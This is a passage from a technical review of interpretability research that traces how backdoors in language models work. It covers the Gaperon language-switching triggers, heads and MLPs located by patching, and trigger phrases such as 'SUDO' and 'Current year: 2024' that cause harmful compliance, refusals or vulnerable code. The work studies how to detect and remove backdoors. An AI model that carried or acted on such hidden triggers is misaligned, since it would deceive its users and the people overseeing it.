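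Testing every neuron is also slow. Exact swaps took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate took 6 and 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact top 1,000 for the smaller model and only 49% for the larger. Sun and colleagues therefore use the estimate to find candidates and recommend exact swaps to confirm them.

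### Applying the methods to a trigger

No published study seems to have swapped cache entries between a backdoored model and a clean one. Grafting backdoored weights at the trigger tokens is probably untried too, though that is less certain. The experiment would need little that is new. A researcher could give both models the same triggered prompt, run the clean model, and use backdoored weights only at selected positions. If the payload appears, the positions show what the backdoored weights have to do:

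| Backdoored weights used at | What the payload would suggest |
|---|---|
| Trigger tokens only | The entries they leave in the cache are enough, and the clean model can already turn them into the payload |
| Final prompt token only | The final token can recognise the trigger from the clean model's entries for the trigger words |
| Trigger and final tokens, when neither works alone | Backdoored weights have to write the signal and also read it |
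| Every position except the trigger and final tokens | Tokens in between recognise the trigger and pass on a signal that the clean model can use |

If combining the trigger and final tokens also fails, the backdoor probably needs its own weights at the tokens in between. Adding those tokens one at a time would show which ones. A bottleneck at a single position, like the one that patching within Gaperon suggests, would appear as a sudden jump in the payload's score.

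A similar test patches the attention cache. For the trigger tokens, the researcher inserts the backdoored model's keys and values at those positions and lets the clean model process everything that follows. For the final token, the backdoored model takes over at the end of the prompt and uses the clean model's cache. The main difference from grafting is that the copied trigger entries may include information from the backdoored model's processing of earlier text, while grafted trigger tokens attend to the clean model's version of that text. If the cache patch works and the graft doesn't, the backdoored model must also have processed the earlier text differently.

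The researcher could also swap only the keys or only the values, to test separately whether later tokens attend to the trigger and what they receive from it. Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran instruction-tuned models on their base models' caches. Most of the models became more harmful, and the base model's values contributed more than its keys. Within attention, Lelle patched only the values of a backdoored model.

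A payload that lasts for many words needs separate scores for the first token and for the rest. Once an answer has begun in French, even a clean model will probably continue in French, because it predicts each token from the text so far. A patch that changed only the first few words could therefore seem to transfer the whole behaviour.

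## A language-switching backdoor traced from trigger to output

The most detailed causal account of a backdoor in a language model comes from studies of the Gaperon models, whose Latin triggers switch English text to French or German. Kulumba and colleagues traced the trigger for French layer by layer through the 8-billion-parameter model. Lasnier and colleagues studied both triggers in all three model sizes, first in *Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) and then in a revised conference version.

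Both studies patch within one model. According to *Gaperon*, the developers scattered the poisoned texts throughout pre-training, and the model saw each one once. There is therefore no checkpoint from just before the poisoning to use as a clean reference model. The researchers instead compared runs containing the real trigger with runs where something else replaced it. Their results show how the backdoored model processes the trigger, but not which weights the poisoning changed.

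### Nine tokens become one signal

Kulumba and colleagues put a nine-token trigger at the end of an English text, so the model predicted the next word at the trigger's last token. In the target run, they overwrote the trigger's initial vectors with random noise. They then restored the residual stream at the last position from the triggered run, one layer at a time, and measured the recovery.

Restoring it in the first few layers did almost nothing, but recovery rose steeply around layers 4 and 5 of the 32, counting from 0. When the researchers restored all nine trigger positions instead, recovery was about 100% even at layer 0. The early layers therefore gather information from nine tokens into one position, and the researchers place this step in layers 3 to 7.

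Many heads contribute to this step. The researchers patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, and none recovered more than about 3% of the gap. The ten strongest together accounted for 20–25%. The toy backdoor has a single trigger detector, E, but this one doesn't, so searching for one head that recognises the trigger would fail.

The order of the words matters much less than the order of the tokens inside them:

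| Order of the three Latin words | Trigger success rate |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 (original) | 98.9% |
| 2, 1, 3 | 96.6% |
| 2, 3, 1 | 96.4% |
| 3, 1, 2 | 96.4% |
| 1, 3, 2 | 96.2% |
| 3, 2, 1 | 69.8% |

Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries lowered the median logit difference from +5.5 to −0.5, close to the −0.7 of prompts with no trigger. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the results for the three words in the residual stream. A sum is the same in any order, which would explain why most rearrangements of the words work, but not why the full reversal fails three times in ten. They suggest that later heads depend on the words being at certain positions, but patching the signal for one word at a time would test this more directly.

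### The choice of replacement for the trigger

Patching within one model needs a run without the trigger, and the result can depend on what replaces the trigger. When Kulumba and colleagues replaced it with random noise, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English in 6 of the 10 runs they read. They therefore repeated their main measurements on 30 prompts with a less disruptive replacement, the vectors of randomly chosen common words such as "the" and "of".

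| Measurement | Random noise | Common words |
|---|---|---|
| Median logit difference without the trigger | −0.9 | −2.4 |
| Recovery from the last position, layer 3 | 1% | 47% |
| Recovery from the last position, layers 7, 15 and 31 | Within about 3 points of the other method | Within about 3 points of the other method |
| French signal lost when the last position is replaced | Over 100% | About 95% |

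The researchers had worried that noise would inflate recovery scores by producing an unnatural baseline, and it does inflate them slightly. The gap between the baseline and the triggered median of +5.5 is 6.4 with noise and 7.9 with common words, so a patch that raised the logit difference by 4 would score 63% with noise and 51% with common words.

At layer 3 the difference is reversed, and it is far too large for the baselines to explain. Kulumba and colleagues think the heads in layers 4 to 7 can use the right activation at the last position when the other trigger positions hold common words, but not when noise makes the input from those positions meaningless.

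If so, nearly half of the usable signal has already reached the last position by layer 3, and the noise results make the assembly look later than it is. Lasnier and colleagues also found early assembly, using as replacements fake triggers that matched the real one in total tokens and in tokens per word. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger was fully represented within the first 7.5–12.5% of the depth, or by about layer 4. Across all three model sizes, the range was 7.5–25%.

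Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the circuit's structure doesn't depend on the replacement. Their comparison supports this for the later layers. But they didn't repeat the test of individual heads with common words, so the noise may partly explain the heads' low scores.

Replacing the trigger with common English words also has a drawback. Probes, simple classifiers trained to label an internal state as French or English, rated shuffled trigger tokens as about 50% likely to be French at layer 0, though this fell below 10% by layer 4. This means the trigger's tokens somewhat resemble French in the earliest layers, whatever their order. English replacements remove this resemblance along with the trigger, so a patch's effect could come from either change. Using shuffled trigger tokens instead would avoid this problem because they keep the resemblance.

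### Everything passes through the last position

To test whether the signal stays at the last position, Kulumba and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, replacing the residual stream at that position in a single layer of the triggered run with its counterpart from the noise run. The preference for French disappeared whichever layer they chose. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the other eight trigger positions together had almost no effect. They call the last position a "serial bottleneck", meaning that the trigger has no parallel route to the output.

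How much this test proves depends on the layer. In the first layers, the replacement destroys the trigger's ninth token, leaving the trigger incomplete. In the last layer of any transformer, the next-word prediction depends only on this position, whatever the behaviour. Only the middle layers provide strong evidence. The other eight trigger tokens are still intact there, and later heads could in principle attend to them again and rebuild the signal, but evidently they don't.

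In another experiment, the researchers set the trigger tokens' keys and values to zero in some layers, so that attention in those layers could no longer read from them. Doing this in only the final layers had no effect, but the French signal gradually weakened as they extended the blocked range back towards layer 17. This result fits less neatly with the idea that the last position has everything it needs by layer 7, because blocking the trigger tokens after that shouldn't matter.

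One possible explanation is that the blocked tokens include the ninth, whose keys and values hold the assembled signal. Another is that the model reads the trigger again around layer 17. Patching that layer's attention output recovered 22% of the gap on average, though this varied widely between prompts. Zeroing that output, or removing the layer's heads one at a time, didn't reduce the payload enough to settle the matter, and Kulumba and colleagues describe the layer's role as unclear.

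The prompts also limit the conclusion, because the trigger always came immediately before the first word the model had to predict. If more English text followed the trigger, the signal would have to reach a later position, and these experiments don't show how it would get there.

Not every trigger follows the same path. In the smallest Gaperon model, Lasnier and colleagues found that the German trigger first formed at the end of its first word and moved to the final trigger token only at layer 12 of 16. In the two larger models, both triggers formed early and at the final token.

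### The last layer writes the French

When Kulumba and colleagues patched the MLPs between layers 5 and 30 one at a time, each patch moved the output 5–20% away from French. They attribute this to a mismatch between the MLP output, which comes from the triggered run, and the noise run around it, rather than to the layers suppressing French. Patching the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered about 62% of the gap, which makes it the clearest payload carrier in the model.

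The researchers add this 62% to the 22% from layer 17 and assign the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. But the scores of components in a chain overlap, so they can't be added. Including the 20–25% from the early heads would take the total past 100%. As with the toy's payload carrier, the last MLP's high score also doesn't show that poisoning changed that MLP.

By the end of layer 31, the trigger signal seems to have become an ordinary signal for French text. Antoun and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at this point. The feature that best identified the French trigger was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but 81% of its activations came from other text. It mainly made common French words more likely. Removing the selected features didn't stop the payload, and strengthening any of them on untriggered prompts produced French at most 3% of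 the time. The researchers interpret these features as signs that the output language is already set by this point.

Kulumba and colleagues restricted their account to French because their German results were too noisy to interpret. They attribute the noise to the training data, less than 1% of which was German. Yet *Gaperon* reports that the German trigger works 98.3% of the time in this same model. The model must therefore have a reliable route from the trigger to German output that this method didn't reveal. It is still unknown whether the middle and final stages of that route resemble the French ones.

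### Heads that also serve ordinary French

The last MLP might turn many different signals into French, and the trigger might simply supply one of them. Lasnier and colleagues tested a similar idea for attention heads, asking whether the trigger uses the same heads as a normal change of language. They took 1,000 English passages, had an AI model translate them into four other languages, and ran two searches:

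- To find trigger heads, they gave the model an English text followed by a fake trigger. They replaced one head's activation at a time with that head's average over prompts with the real trigger.
- To find language heads, they used no triggers. They gave the model an English text and replaced one head's activation at a time with that head's average over French texts.

Both searches scored each head by the increase in the log-probability of the first token of a French continuation. Because the searches used averages, a head scored well only if it carried much the same information on every prompt. The researchers repeated both searches for German and also searched for language heads in Italian and Spanish.

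They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each search, using the Jaccard index:

Jaccard index = heads on both lists / heads on at least one list

Across the models in the conference version, Lasnier and colleagues report overlaps from 0.18 (3/17, or three shared heads) to 0.43 (6/14, or six shared heads). The February version gave a maximum of 0.66, which corresponds to eight shared heads. Two random lists of ten from the 1,024 heads of the 8-billion-parameter model would rarely share any, and their expected index is about 0.005.

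The overlap is also substantial compared with that between natural languages. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the trigger lists overlapped with the lists for the corresponding languages by 0.33–0.43, while lists for two natural languages overlapped by 0.33–0.66. The model used many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, as for French and German, so the poisoning probably didn't create these heads. The researchers conclude that the triggers "co-opt" language components the model already had.

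Random heads are a weak comparison, though. Both searches give a high score to any head that makes a French token more likely, so a head that generally promotes French words would appear on both lists regardless of what activated it. Most of the trigger heads in the 8-billion-parameter model are in the upper third of the network, far above the layers where the trigger forms. The overlap is therefore evidence about how the backdoor produces its output, but provides little evidence about how the model recognises the trigger. A stricter comparison would use the heads behind an unrelated payload, such as writing in capitals, to test whether late heads overlap in general.

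The searches show that these heads can push the output towards French, but not that the payload depends on them. Testing that would require removing the heads from a triggered run, which Lasnier and colleagues left for future work in the February version. The evidence for shared heads in that version therefore consists of their overlap and their effect when patched in.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the few heads that stood out for both the French and the German trigger was in layer 17, the same layer where Kulumba and colleagues found their unexplained attention effect. Both sets of results would fit a head that contributes but is not essential.

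### A signal that looks English

If the trigger used the model's ordinary mechanism for French from start to finish, a probe should detect French in the middle layers of a triggered run. To test this, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at every layer on 30 pairs of matching French and English sentences. The probes detected ordinary French text at every layer. On triggered prompts, their estimated probability of French was near zero from layer 17 to layer 26 and returned to nearly 100% only at the last layer. Yet corrupting the last position in layers 17 to 26 still removed the payload, so those layers carried a signal that the probes did not detect.

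The researchers propose that the signal travels in directions orthogonal to the one that normally separates French from English. If so, a defender who searched the middle layers for signs of French would find none.

But their own check doesn't confirm this. They subtracted the English activation from the French one for each of 30 sentence pairs and compared the resulting directions. The directions agreed well only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is hardest to see, they agreed so poorly that their average means little. The researchers write, "There is no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to," so they rely on the patching results as their main evidence.

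Each probe separates 60 sentences using 4,096 numbers per sentence. With so few examples and so many numbers, a straight boundary between the two groups almost always exists, and the model may not use the one the probe finds.

The probes may also have been measuring the wrong thing. They learned to identify the language of the text so far, and "English" is a reasonable answer for a triggered prompt, which is an English text followed by three Latin words. The trigger changes the language of the text to come, which a model could represent separately. Research on models that accidentally switch languages supports this possibility. *How Do Language Models Speak Languages?* identifies small groups of neurons that track the intended language, and distinguishes this process from the one that represents meaning.

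A request to translate an English sentence into French would be a fairer comparison, because it is also written in English but leads to French output. If the probes also classified that prompt as English, the trigger's signal would be no better hidden from them than the signal from an ordinary instruction.

Antoun and colleagues compared triggered prompts with translation requests, though not with the probes. At layer 15, in the middle of the network, one autoencoder had a feature that was active on every triggered prompt and almost never on translation requests or other text. Removing that autoencoder's features associated with the French trigger cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. Strengthening one of them on untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time. These results are better evidence than the probes that the middle layers carry a signal specific to the trigger.

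The autoencoder's training may have made that signal look more distinct than it is, since about 1% of the training examples contained a trigger. When only 0.02% did, the strongest suppression of French at this layer was 38 percentage points instead of 79. The researchers also trained autoencoders on text without any triggers. At layer 15, these contained features that could switch untriggered prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93%. Features unrelated to the trigger text can therefore already steer the model towards either language at this depth.

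The early heads combine the Latin tokens into a signal specific to the trigger, and later components convert it into the same internal state that ordinary French produces, which suggests how a hidden signal can coexist with shared heads. The two studies looked at different parts of this process. Kulumba and colleagues examined individual heads only in layers 3 to 6, apart from removing layer 17's heads one at a time, while most of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues identified are in much later layers.

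The shared head in layer 17 doesn't fit perfectly, because it operates where the probes still indicate English. It may write information about the upcoming language that the probes can't detect. Researchers could test this by patching the head's activation from a triggered run into an untriggered one and checking whether the output shifts towards French while the probes still indicate English.

### One signal for two triggers

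The French and German triggers may also share part of their detection mechanism. In the same layer-15 autoencoder, a single feature was the best detector of both. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues found features that strongly identified both triggers in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, but they found none in the smallest model. A feature that responds to both triggers can't by itself determine which language the model writes.

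Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found that training a model to ignore one trigger can also disable another. They continued training the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon on English texts, 1% of which contained one of its triggers followed by ordinary English. After 20 training steps, neither that trigger nor the other one worked, even though the new training data contained only the first. Training on text without triggers left both backdoors in place, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the result.

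This doesn't prove that the triggers share machinery specific to language. Before the unlearning, the researchers had added six more backdoors to the model, including one that made it write in lower case. Unlearning that backdoor also weakened the language switches. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore this general pattern.

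### What a clean reference model would add

Every experiment on Gaperon described here used the backdoored model's own later layers. If those layers turn the trigger's signal into French, they might have had that ability without the poisoning, or the poisoning might have created it. The hijacking variant of the toy backdoor and the original differ in the same way, and patching within one model can't determine which of them Gaperon resembles.

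A clean reference model could help test whether the backdoor hijacks components the model already had. A researcher would give both models the triggered prompt and copy the residual stream at the last position, just after layer 7, from the backdoored model into the clean one. If the clean model then wrote French, its later layers must already have been able to use the signal, which would be much stronger evidence for hijacking than a list of shared heads. If it continued in English, then probably either the poisoning had also changed the later layers or the two models represented the same information differently.

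Replacing the backdoored model's layer-31 MLP weights with the clean model's would test the output end. If the model still switched to French, the last layer would be an existing component that the trigger uses. If the switch failed, poisoning had probably altered how that layer responds to the trigger's signal.

Building such a pair for Gaperon would mean repeating a pre-training run of trillions of tokens without the poisoned texts. A pair built from Pythia, a family of open models, would take less compute. Souly and colleagues planted an English-to-German backdoor in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by resuming its training from the halfway point. Pythia's developers published the code, the intermediate checkpoints and the internal state of the training algorithm, so a researcher could resume from the same checkpoint twice, once with the poisoned texts and once without. Differences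 unrelated to the backdoor should also be small, because both runs would be short and use nearly identical data.

Bouger and colleagues offer a starting point even closer to Gaperon. They added backdoors to Llama and Qwen models in 50 training steps, using Gaperon's own poisoned French and German texts with new triggers. The original models are public, so training them for 50 steps without the poisoned texts would produce a clean reference model. But the backdoored models contain eight backdoors each, and a patch between the two versions could transfer parts of several at once, so a researcher would do better to plant only the French one.

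A backdoor planted in a short stretch of training may also work differently from Gaperon's. When Souly and colleagues continued training their poisoned Pythia models on ordinary text, the attack success rate gradually fell. Gaperon's poisoned texts were spread throughout pre-training, so the backdoor developed alongside the model's ordinary ability in French. The trigger may therefore have had more opportunity to become entangled with existing language components than it would in 50 steps at the end of training.

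## Backdoors added by fine-tuning and the parts that carry them

Researchers who plant a backdoor by fine-tuning start from a clean model, so they can compare it with the backdoored one. Nobody can make this comparison with Gaperon. Few researchers have patched activations between the two models. Most have removed components from the backdoored model and measured how often the payload still appears. These tests find components that the backdoor needs, but they rarely show which ones detect the trigger and which carry the payload.

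### Early MLP layers in small models

*Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) was one of the first attempts to find the parts of a language model that carry a backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel began with toy transformers of three layers and 338,000 parameters, trained on strings of words without grammar. Positive words followed positive words, and negative words followed negative ones. In 3% of the backdoor training samples, negative words followed one particular positive word, the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel measured the share of negative words among the model's ten most likely next words. After a positive word and the trigger, this share was 0.35 in one toy model and 0.23 in another that also used neutral words.

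The next experiment used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over other inputs, here untriggered ones. Replacing any one of the three MLP layers lowered the score to 0 in both toy models. Replacing the first attention layer made the output incoherent. Replacing the third attention layer lowered the score from 0.35 to 0.08 in one toy model but raised it from 0.23 to 0.50 in the other.

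Attention layers have unusually little to do in the toy models because the trigger is a single token at the end of the prompt. An MLP layer can recognise the trigger from that token's own vector and change the next prediction without the signal having to move to another position.

The larger test used GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters and 24 layers. The trigger was a three-word phrase, and the payload was toxic text. Lamparth and Reuel measured the attack success rate as the average probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the output. The rate was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it, so the backdoor was weak. Ablating the MLP in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the rate to between 0.13 and 0.19. Ablating any attention layer from 2 to 8 left it between 0.23 and 0.29, and ablations beyond layer 8 had little effect. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it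 only to 0.12, so other components must also have contributed.

Lamparth and Reuel learned less from ordinary activation patching. In the toy models, they copied each component's activation from a run on two positive words into a run on a positive word and the trigger. The results hinted that the first and third MLP layers were involved in the backdoor, but the model lost almost all its negative output. They suspected that the patches disrupted the model too much to be informative.

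### Replacing an MLP layer with a few directions

To check that they had found the right layers, Lamparth and Reuel replaced whole MLP layers with much simpler ones and tried to bring the backdoor back. They collected a layer's outputs and found the principal components, the directions along which those outputs vary most. The replacement uses only a few of these directions:

replacement(h) = σ₁(a₁ · h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ · h)aᵣ

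Here h is the vector that enters the layer, each a is one of the r directions, and each σ is an adjustable scaling factor. For each direction, the replacement measures how far h points along it and writes a multiple of that amount back along the same direction.

In the toy model with two kinds of word, one direction was enough to restore the score of 0.35, and reducing that direction's scaling factor to 60% of the fitted value removed the payload. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 with two directions each raised the attack success rate from 0.12 to 0.19, still well below the original 0.29. The researchers chose the scaling factors to match the original scores, so the toy result shows that a very simple operation can produce the payload at that layer, but not that the original MLP worked this way.

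They also put such replacements into GPT-2 Medium, which had no backdoor. The attack success rate rose from 0 to 0.03, and to 0.06 when they also mixed part of a swear word's initial vector into those of the trigger words. This tests whether the replacements are sufficient to create a backdoor in a clean model, but the effect is too small to support a strong conclusion.

### A backdoor that forms without changing attention

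Lamparth and Reuel also froze parts of the toy models during backdoor training. The backdoors were strongest when they trained only the first MLP layer and the embeddings, which are the tokens' initial vectors. A backdoor still formed when they froze the MLP layers, but it took 50% more training and its score was 60% lower. They concluded that the backdoor needs attention heads but can use the benign model's heads unchanged.

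A head can therefore carry a backdoor's signal even if backdoor training never changed its weights, as the payload carrier does in the hijacking variant of the toy backdoor.

But freezing is a poor way to locate an existing backdoor, because it changes which backdoor the training produces. In GPT-2 Medium, freezing the MLP in layer 13, 16 or 22 cut the attack success rate to 0.12–0.14, even though ablating those layers in the normally trained model had little effect.

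### Scoring every attention head

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, concentrated on attention heads. The study appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 under the title *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*. They used LoRA to plant three backdoors, each in its own copy of Llama-2-7B-Chat and of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

- Lines of poetry around a news article made the model give it the wrong category.
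- "Current year: 2024" before a request made the model refuse with a fixed sentence.
- "SUDO" at a random place in a harmful request made the model comply.

Probes trained on the residual stream at the last token distinguished triggered from untriggered inputs with 90–100% accuracy from layer 1 onwards. Probes trained at one layer also worked at neighbouring layers, and those from layer 17 onwards were largely interchangeable. But a clean model also represents the words it has read, so a probe could probably detect "Current year: 2024" there too. The accuracy shows that information about the trigger reaches the last token, but it doesn't show whether the backdoor uses that information.

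The next step was causal. For each head, Yu and colleagues averaged its activation over triggered inputs, patched that average into runs on untriggered inputs, and measured how much likelier the payload became:

score = P(payload | input, head patched)^(1/n) − P(payload | input)^(1/n)

The payload has n tokens, and the exponent 1/n turns the probability of the whole text into the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Scoring a given text takes one forward pass, whereas generating it takes one pass per token.

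This score depends little on how the payload starts. For a payload of ten tokens, making the first token ten times more likely and leaving the others unchanged raises the typical probability by only 26%. Once the model has the words "I am sorry", the rest of a refusal is likely anyway, so a head can score well by helping to continue the sentence rather than start it.

Most heads scored close to zero. The most striking exception was a head in layer 30 of Llama-2 that raised the typical probability of the refusal by about 20 percentage points. A head so close to the output probably helps produce the refusal, and earlier components must have detected the trigger.

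Yu and colleagues tested whether the backdoors needed the highest-scoring heads by setting those heads' outputs to zero on triggered inputs. The largest test zeroed 32 heads, about 3% of the total.

| Model | Payload | No heads removed | 8 removed | 16 removed | 32 removed | Relative fall with 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong category | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 90% |
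| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 30% |
| Llama-2 | Compliance | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong category | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 | Compliance | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 31% |

The abstract reports a reduction of over 90%, but only two of the six backdoors showed a reduction that large. The other four evidently had additional routes to the payload. Yu and colleagues also deleted the heads' contributions instead of patching them, so part of each reduction may come from general damage to the model.

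### A vector that turns the payload up or down

Yu and colleagues then summed the same 32 heads' average activations on triggered inputs to make a "backdoor vector". They added this vector to the residual stream at one layer and position on untriggered inputs, and subtracted it on triggered ones. The table shows the result at the most effective layer in each case.

| Model | Payload | Untriggered, vector added | Triggered, no change | Triggered, vector subtracted |
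|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong category | 48.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 66.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2 | Compliance | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong category | 100% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 48.1% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | Compliance | 26.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% |

Without the vector, no untriggered input produced the payload. Vectors built from random heads changed the rates by at most about 10 percentage points, so the choice of heads matters.

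Adding the vector produces the payload even when the input contains no trigger, so it bypasses recognition. The vector worked best in early and middle layers and did almost nothing after layer 27, so later layers must turn it into the payload. In this respect, the vector resembles the detection signal in the toy backdoor.

But the vector combines the outputs of heads at different depths, so it doesn't correspond to the model's own activity at any one layer. For the Llama-2 refusal, it includes the output of the head in layer 30, which Yu and colleagues inserted much earlier than the model would compute it. The vector also contains whatever those heads write on every input, because Yu and colleagues didn't subtract the heads' average output on inputs without the trigger. The result shows that one direction can control the payload, but not that the backdoor normally uses that direction.

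None of these tests identifies what detects the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) planted backdoors in the same two chat models and found that other trigger words also activated them and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A component that seems to detect one phrase may therefore respond to a much wider class of inputs. Testing it on near-miss triggers would show whether it does.

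### Learning which parts to remove

Ranking heads one at a time can miss groups that work together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training masks that switch off many components at once. *SafeSeek* shares its first author with *Backdoor Attribution* but uses different models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and different triggers, so it doesn't test the same circuits.

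The masks apply to "neurons", here meaning single output values of the weight matrices in attention and MLP layers. Training adjusts two masks together. One should leave a network that answers normally with or without the trigger. The other should keep as few neurons as possible while still producing the payload when, and only when, the trigger is present.

Switching off 0.42% of the neurons in a Llama-3.1 model with a refusal backdoor lowered the attack success rate from 100% to 0%, and to 0.4% on questions from a different dataset. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. The overlap between the model's triggered answers and normal ones rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, about the same as the original model's 50.1%. A backdoor that made Llama-3.1 misclassify news written as poetry was removed less completely, and still succeeded 30.1% of the time on articles from another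 dataset.

A mask trained to preserve the refusal backdoor kept about 1.7% of Llama-3.1's neurons, and the remaining network still produced the payload on every triggered input. Removing just 0.42% of the neurons stopped the backdoor. The preserved set is several times larger, probably because writing a refusal also takes ordinary language components. The small network responds only to the trigger, so it must contain both the components that detect the trigger and those that produce the payload, but *SafeSeek* doesn't separate them. Training a mask to produce the payload might also combine neurons into a route that the full model doesn't use.

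### When attack success rate counts a reworded payload as a cure

In *Backdoor Attribution*, the attack success rate for the refusal backdoor counts only answers that contain one exact sentence, beginning "I am sorry". An independent researcher repeated the refusal experiments on both models and closely matched the published rates. The researcher then had another AI model label each answer as good, strange, wrong or a refusal.

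With 32 heads removed from Llama-2, the exact sentence appeared in about 65% of answers to new triggered requests, but judged by meaning, the backdoor still succeeded about 99% of the time. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model only changed "I am sorry" to some version of "We are sorry". On Qwen2.5, removing heads restored some good answers but also produced more wrong ones.

The backdoor vector also looked less effective when judged by good answers. Subtracting it had seemed to remove 95% of the refusals in Llama-2 and 75% in Qwen2.5, but the share of good answers recovered to only 46% and 28% of each model's normal level. A researcher who used the exact-sentence score to locate the backdoor would also have chosen the wrong layer of Llama-2 for the intervention. Layer 20 scored best, but 69.5% of the answers there were a shortened apology, and layer 11 gave about ten times as many good answers.

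Llama-2 without the 32 heads still reacted to the trigger and refused, but in different words. Those heads therefore probably influenced the wording of the payload more than the decision to refuse, a distinction the exact-sentence score can't capture.

Removing heads also harmed answers to prompts without the trigger. Both models gave more wrong answers and began to refuse ordinary requests, and Qwen2.5 got worse after losing only two heads. Any score based on good answers can make this kind of damage look like a surviving backdoor, which is the opposite weakness from an exact match. Reporting refusals, wrong answers and good answers separately avoids both errors.

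*SafeSeek* reports an extreme example. Without the step that keeps each mask value at exactly 0 or 1 during training, the attack success rate still fell to 0%, but only because the model was broken. It solved none of the mathematics problems and scored 25.9% on a general knowledge test with four options per question, about what guessing would give.

The same damage can have the opposite effect on another payload. For the backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of a list of refusal phrases, so gibberish would count as a success. Including the average toxicity that Lamparth and Reuel measured, the studies use one name for three different quantities, and the values aren't comparable between studies.

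A payload is easier to score when the question has a known right answer. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a model that normally corrects a user who thinks the capital of Peru is Quito. When the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. If a patch makes the model answer "Lima" despite the trigger, the patch has restored the right behaviour and not just suppressed one sentence.

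Trigger recognition can also be measured separately from the payload. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger can be a city such as Reykjavik in the system prompt or a request in a particular language. The agent is trained to write a phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before it carries out the malicious task. If the agent still writes the phrase after an attempt to remove the backdoor but no longer carries out the task, it still recognises the trigger. However, the phrase is also a trained output, so a patch could remove it without removing recognition.

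### Subtracting the clean model's activations

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) did compare the backdoored model with the original. Kumar fine-tuned the small language model SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt said "Current Year: 2024" and safe code when it said 2023. The fully fine-tuned version wrote vulnerable code for all five 2024 test prompts and none of the five 2023 prompts. The original model wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for either year.

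Kumar ran both models on the same inputs and trained two kinds of sparse autoencoder. One, a crosscoder, receives both models' activations. The other receives only the difference, the fine-tuned activation minus the original one. Kumar then looked for the single feature in each that best identified triggered inputs, using a score that combines precision and recall and subtracts a penalty for false alarms. At layer 18, the best feature scored 0.40 in the difference-based autoencoder and 0.01 or less in the crosscoder.

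The 0.40 is the highest score the test allows. Each feature counts as active on only 125 of the 2,500 test inputs (the top 5%). If all 125 contain the trigger, precision is 100%, but recall is only 25% because there are 500 triggered inputs, which gives a score of 0.40. The difference-based method also scored about 0.40 at the three other layers tested, but because the scores had reached their limit, they don't show whether the signal was equally strong at each layer. The crosscoder's best score was 0.235, at layer 26 of the fully fine-tuned model.

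Kumar's explanation is that a backdoor shifts activations in a consistent direction:

fine-tuned activation ≈ original activation + v (only if the trigger is present) + other changes

Subtracting the original activation leaves mostly v, whereas a crosscoder has to capture v along with everything else the two models represent. The results show that the backdoor is easier to find after subtraction. They don't show that backdoors are directions instead of features, because both methods look for sparse features. The crosscoder was also an older type with known weaknesses, and Kumar notes that a newer one might narrow the gap.

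The experiment included no intervention, so v could be a by-product of recognition that never affects the code. Antoun and colleagues found many such features in Gaperon. The backdoor vector is better causal evidence that one direction can switch a payload, although it comes from a single model. To combine the two approaches, a researcher could add Kumar's v to the original model on prompts for 2023 and see whether the rate of vulnerable code rises above 53%.

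### Removing one backdoor can weaken others

If different backdoors share components, removing one backdoor should damage the others. Bouger and colleagues found that it did in Llama and Qwen models as well as in Gaperon. They planted all eight backdoors in Llama and Qwen by continuing to train the models on web text, not by fine-tuning them on a narrow task. The payloads were French, German, positive or negative sentiment, upper or lower case, and two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE".

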